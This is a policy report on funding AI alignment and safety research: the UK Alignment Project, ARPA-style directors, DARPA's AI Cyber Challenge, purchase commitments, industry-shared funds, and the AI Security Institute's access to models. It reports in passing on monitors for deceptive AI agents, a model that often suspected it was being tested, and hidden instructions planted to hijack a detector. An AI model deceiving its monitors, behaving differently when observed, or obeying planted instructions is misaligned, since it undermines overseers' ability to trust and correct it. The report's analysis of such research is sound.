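The UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a grant programme with a pooled fund of just over £15 million, on 30 July 2025. Its first partners included Canada's AI safety institute, UKRI, ARIA, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and several charitable funders. Researchers anywhere could apply for up to £1 million. Government Transformation's *UK leads global push on safe AI with £15m Alignment Project* reports that the project also offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, and venture capital for start-ups.

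The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* set a timetable that was fast for a research grant. Applications closed on 10 September, and the institute planned to tell applicants a week later whether they had reached the next stage. Shortlisted teams would then spend four weeks improving their proposals with a research sponsor from the institute and get a decision in November. The institute announced the grants in February 2026, almost seven months after the launch.

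By February, OpenAI, Microsoft, Australia's AI safety institute and three other funders had joined. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts OpenAI's contribution at £5.6 million, or 21% of the £27 million total. More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 based on relevance, feasibility, innovation, "actionability" and the team's ability. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals and chose 60 to fund. About one in 13 applications succeeded overall, as did more than half of those shortlisted.

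The announcement doesn't define actionability, though it sounds like the test of whether a project has a named adopter. The three projects the announcement describes are mostly fundamental research. LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is designing an AI system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, including what a system should remember or forget.

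The third team, at Stanford, is working on the procedure that adjusts a model during training, so that the result of training is easier to predict and steer. The team will also test whether a change inside the model speeds up training and improves performance. If the change does, developers will be keen to adopt it, but the grant will also have paid for capability research.

The programme's future is less certain than its first announcements suggested. In February 2026 the government expected to open a second round that summer. By August, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, the institute had closed applications and thought a similar programme unlikely in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. Mathematicians and economists who might move into alignment have less reason to do so if they don't know when they can next apply. The institute could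 have started a second round cheaply by returning to the 41 shortlisted proposals it didn't fund.

### Directors who can stop a project

ARIA's cancellation of £18 million in funding shows that a programme director can stop work quickly when circumstances change, but not whether directors get more research into use. The American agency ARPA-E, which has funded high-risk energy research since 2009, has a longer record.

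Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues (2020) compared 25 start-ups that ARPA-E funded in 2010 with rejected applicants and with other clean-energy start-ups. The funded companies filed patents at about twice the rate of the other start-ups. They did better in business than the rejected applicants, but were no more successful than other clean-energy start-ups at raising venture capital, surviving or finding a buyer. The sample is small, and some of the patents may reflect ARPA-E's skill in choosing companies. Still, the results suggest that a director can produce good technology that lacks customers.

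A director can reduce that problem by recruiting the customer first, as ARPA-H did when it brought the hospital group Kaiser Permanente into its heart-failure programme. The benefits agency could do the same by signing up 20 offices before choosing any teams.

Directors also choose projects differently from panels. Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney found in ARPA-E's records that its directors tended to favour proposals that divided the reviewers, which would rank lower by average score. This could suit alignment research, where specialists disagree about which approaches have any chance of working. But a director with a mistaken theory can also spend a whole programme's budget on it.

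### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA and ARPA-H ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. Teams had to build systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. The contest was about cyber defence rather than AI safety, but its rules and results are public, so it is a useful test of whether prizes get research into use.

Seven of the 42 teams reached the final, and DARPA gave each finalist $2 million at that stage (DARPA, 2024). The top three then won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. Because of the early payments, finalists didn't have to fund the second year entirely themselves, which removed some of the risk that usually keeps universities and small companies out of prize contests.

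*SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the final from the organisers' database, the teams' code and conversations with both. The final ran for about 143 hours, during which nobody could touch the systems. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language model credits. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in real programs, including some used in health care. They wrote most of the flaws by hand so that a model couldn't recall the answer from its training data.

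| What a system submitted | Points |
|---|---|
| An input that triggers a flaw | 1 to 2 |
| A repair that removes the flaw and keeps the program working | 3 to 6 |
| A verdict on whether a bug report is genuine | 0.5 to 1 |
| A report linking findings about the same flaw | −7 to 7 |

Early answers scored up to twice as much as late ones. The organisers tested each repair against the triggering inputs from every team, so a system could score for repairing a flaw it hadn't found. They added that rule after the semifinal, where teams with good repairs but weak detection had been at a disadvantage. They also held three unscored rehearsals, which exposed faults in both the organisers' equipment and the teams' systems.

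DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the teams together found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), compared with 37% and 25% in the semifinal. Repairs took 45 minutes on average. The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, with 11 repairs, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, with 12 repaired.

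The systems found 22 planted flaws that fuzzing missed. Fuzzing is a simpler automated method that feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs until something breaks. The systems also missed some flaws that fuzzing could find, often because of ordinary problems such as a full disk. Zhang and colleagues conclude that unreliable engineering limited the teams more than their techniques did, which a laboratory paper might never have revealed.

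DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. Its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives this as the cost per successful task, and gives $359,000 as the cost of computing and model use for the whole round. These figures are hard to reconcile, because $359,000 would pay for about 2,360 successful tasks at that price, more than seven teams could have completed on 63 planted flaws. The total comes to about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws that at least one team repaired. That includes much duplicated work, since seven systems examined the same programs, but no salaries or prizes.

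Many repairs that passed the automatic checks were wrong. When Zhang and colleagues tried two simpler AI agents on the same flaws, human reviewers rejected 38% of one agent's apparently successful repairs and 46% of the other's. Some of the rejected repairs stopped the program from crashing but left the underlying fault in place. Among the finalists, 84% of the winner's repairs were accurate, compared with 79% of the runner-up's and 32% of those from Theori, which came third.

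The scoring rules help explain why a team could do so well with so many bad repairs. A system that was right half the time lost just 6% of its points on a challenge. The runner-up, Trail of Bits (2025), believes penalties for inaccuracy still decided second place. But a volunteer who maintains a program may stop reading the repairs if two in three are wrong. A prize for tools that detect hijacking would need to penalise false alarms at least as heavily as a busy caseworker would.

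DARPA required all seven finalists to release their systems as open-source software, and four did so on the day of the results. DARPA also offered another $1.4 million for putting the technology into software that matters to critical infrastructure. Six months later, Zhang and colleagues found obstacles to wider use. The systems were built for clusters of computers and budgets of hundreds of dollars per challenge, but many maintainers need something cheap that runs on one machine. The OSS-CRS project is working on some of these problems, partly by developing common interfaces and ways to combine several systems.

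Little published evidence shows how many maintainers now use the tools regularly. It is also unclear how much the prize added, because AI companies were improving their models' ability to find flaws at the same time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that organisers enter their own baseline systems in future contests, which would at least show how much the teams had improved on existing methods.

### Promising to buy the result

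A purchase commitment leaves the technical risk with the developer but removes much of the doubt about whether anyone will pay. In the best-known example, five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to supply poor countries with the pneumococcal vaccine, which protects children against a common cause of pneumonia.

From 2009, manufacturers could sign ten-year contracts to supply the vaccine at no more than $3.50 a dose. Donors added another $3.50 to each dose early in the contract, until the company had received its share of the $1.5 billion fund, which depended on how many doses a year it promised. A company that promised 30 million doses a year, out of a target of 200 million, could receive 15% of the fund, or $225 million.

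In *Advance Market Commitments* (2020), the economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder report that the programme had helped immunise more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. The top-up fund cost about $2,100 per life saved, excluding the vaccine's base price. Some of those children would have received the vaccine later anyway, so a better measure of the commitment's effect is how much it sped up coverage. Coverage in these countries caught up with the world average about five years sooner than for the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment.

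The comparison covers only two vaccines, and Kremer had helped to develop the idea of purchase commitments. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières objected that much of the money went to GSK and Pfizer for vaccines they had already developed. This objection matters less if the aim is to get a known product into use, so purchase commitments suit translational research well. The vaccine case is weaker evidence that they would produce a new scientific idea.

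For the hijacking detector, a ministry could promise each of 300 benefits offices £20,000 a year to spend on any product that stops 80% of hijackings in an independent test and flags no more than five innocent letters per 1,000. The ministry would pay up to £6 million a year if a product passed and nothing if none did. But people who write hidden instructions can change them as soon as they learn how the detector works, so the ministry would have to repeat the test with new letters every few months and pay only while the detector kept passing.

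Such a contract would be much harder to write for fundamental research. Nobody can yet specify a test that a model would pass only if it reliably did what its developers intended, and a bad test would reward companies for training models to pass it.

Ordinary government buying can create a weaker commitment. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) proposes that the AI Security Institute help set requirements for companies that test AI used in critical infrastructure. The UK's accreditation service would certify companies that met the requirements, and government departments could buy from the list of certified companies. This would make competent testers easier to find, but without a promised budget, a new company would still have to guess how many customers it would get.

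### Funds shared with companies

Two other pooled funds show how much the arrangements can vary.

| | Alignment Project | AI Safety Fund | Multi-agent fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | July 2025 | Late 2023 | June 2026 |
| Money | £27 million | Over $10 million | Up to $10 million |
| Public partners | UK, Canadian and Australian bodies | None listed | ARIA |
| AI companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Google DeepMind, with support from Google.org |
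| Manager | AI Security Institute | The companies' own forum, since 2025 | Schmidt Sciences |
| Grant size | £50,000 to £1 million | Average above $450,000 in one round | Up to $1 million |

The AI Safety Fund supports work close to what companies and testers already do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects, chosen from more than 100 proposals, that together received over $5 million. Apollo Research is building monitors that look for signs of deception in AI agents without access to the agents' internal workings. Other teams are testing how much AI helps people create biological threats or attack industrial equipment. Many of these projects could plausibly find users, but the announcement doesn't say whether any company has agreed to use the results.

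The Meridian Institute, an independent body, ran the fund at first. When the institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing, the Frontier Model Forum took over. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the forum, so an industry body now manages grants for research that may find fault with its members' products. The forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent obstacles to safety.

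The multi-agent fund covers failures when AI agents from different organisations interact. Delaney and colleagues had found no papers in this area from three leading companies. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) asks for realistic test environments, studies of how groups of agents behave, stress tests of identity and reputation systems, and ways to monitor agents in use. The funders expected to announce the awards in autumn 2026.

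Its rules combine features of several of the other models. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, applicants must explain why commercial interests are unlikely to solve their problem, which is a direct test of additionality. Schmidt Sciences normally funds large projects one year at a time and can end its support if progress is poor. This gives the charity some of an ARPA director's power, but it can make it hard for a university to offer a researcher a two-year contract, so the charity will sometimes pay in advance.

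A company can join a multi-agent project but can't lead one. This rule keeps charitable money out of commercial product development, but it may also exclude the people who know how to install a safeguard in a working product. A better rule for translational projects might let a company lead the trial while a university controls the measurements and publishes them.

### What companies bring, and what they may want

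A company partner can give researchers a model, computing power and engineers who know where a technique would fit. OpenAI's research vice-president Mia Glaese welcomed the Alignment Project because it would let independent teams test different assumptions alongside the company's own work. That is a good reason to contribute, but contributing doesn't oblige OpenAI to use what the teams discover. A public partner could ask each company to publish a short response to the results, saying which techniques it will try and why it has rejected the others.

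Kraprayoon proposes a more explicit bargain for the United States. Companies would contribute model access and computing credits to a public research consortium, and publicly funded researchers would work on the companies' deployment problems in return. The companies would see the results early and keep full commercial rights, while the government could use the results freely for its own purposes. Companies could adopt the results quickly under this arrangement, but they would be unlikely to submit addictive products or dangerous business models as problems to work on.

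In-kind contributions can steer research without anyone intending it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave the AI Cyber Challenge finalists $350,000 in credits, or $50,000 per team. Only one team used an open-source model that it had trained further for the task. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the cost and uncertainty of such training, and the free credits can only have made commercial models more attractive. Small grants can have the same effect. Thinking Machines offers safety researchers up to $50,000 in credits for its training service, which can't be spent on other tools or a nurse's time.

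The Alignment Project's advisory board shows how hard it is to find experts without a stake in the field. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists a Google DeepMind scientist among the members, along with Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Yoshua Bengio is also a member, and LawZero, which he founded, won a grant. There is no evidence that any of them improperly influenced a decision, and members of grant boards commonly step aside when their own organisations apply. But neither announcement explains how the project handled such conflicts.

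A 2017 review for Cochrane, a network that collects evidence on health care, compared drug and device studies with and without industry sponsors. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report favourable results for the product and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions. Drug companies often design and run those studies themselves, so an AI company that contributes a fifth of a pooled fund should have less influence. Sponsorship could still have a large effect where only one company can supply the AI model under study.

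Some critics worry more about dependence on foreign companies. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud provider Civo, told Capacity that UK innovation shouldn't rely too heavily on large foreign technology companies with "undue influence" over national data. Boost sells a competing service, and his complaint is mostly about where data is stored, but researchers who depend on one company's credits could lose access mid-project.

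Two safeguards would be easy to adopt. The multi-agent fund normally leaves intellectual property with the researchers, but each funder may add its own conditions to a grant. Publishing those conditions would let outsiders see whether a company could delay or veto a paper. The second safeguard is a "safe harbour", proposed by Longpre and colleagues in 2024, in which AI companies would promise not to sue or ban researchers who test their products in good faith. This would protect even researchers who have no grant, including those whose applications a company-backed fund had rejected.

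### Does the UK institute's voluntary access still suffice?

The AI Security Institute has the same problem on a larger scale, because it needs the companies' permission to test their models before release. It also distributes grant money from OpenAI while evaluating OpenAI's products. So far it has published unwelcome results, such as the finding that GPT-6.2 Astra often suspected it was being tested. That is some evidence of independence, though outsiders can't know what the institute chose to leave out.

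In September 2026 the White House asked leading American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) called the reversal a big win for the UK and reported that its government was preparing to push for tougher security measures and international regulation.

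*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of legal powers over model access among ten gaps in the country's rules. The committee points out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that models will be tested before release, that incidents will be disclosed, or that a company will act if the institute considers a model less safe than the company does.

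The government disagrees about the remedy. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring independent tests, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). He warned that Britain could lose access to technology developed overseas if it acted alone, since the United States and China dominate development of the most advanced models.

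The September episode gives each side some support. Relying on the companies' goodwill failed to secure access, but the obstacle was a request from their own government, which a British law wouldn't have removed. Britain could have refused to let the companies sell an untested model there, but that would have kept the model from British hospitals and businesses. A law would be more useful if a company withheld a model for its own reasons or ignored a serious finding.

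Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the institute should depend less on early access. They want it to develop the market for independent testing and work with ARIA on problems such as tracing what AI agents do. They also advise against making it a research funder, because that could overstretch its technical staff. It already runs several grant programmes, and its researchers spend weeks helping applicants improve their proposals. UKRI could administer the grants while the institute's staff advise on the science.

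The government could also get some access through its own contracts. A department that buys an AI agent needs no new law to require the supplier to let the institute test it, including after each change of model. The developer of the underlying model might refuse, and the condition would cover only products the government wants to buy. But it would cover the agent in the benefits office, where the government is already the customer.
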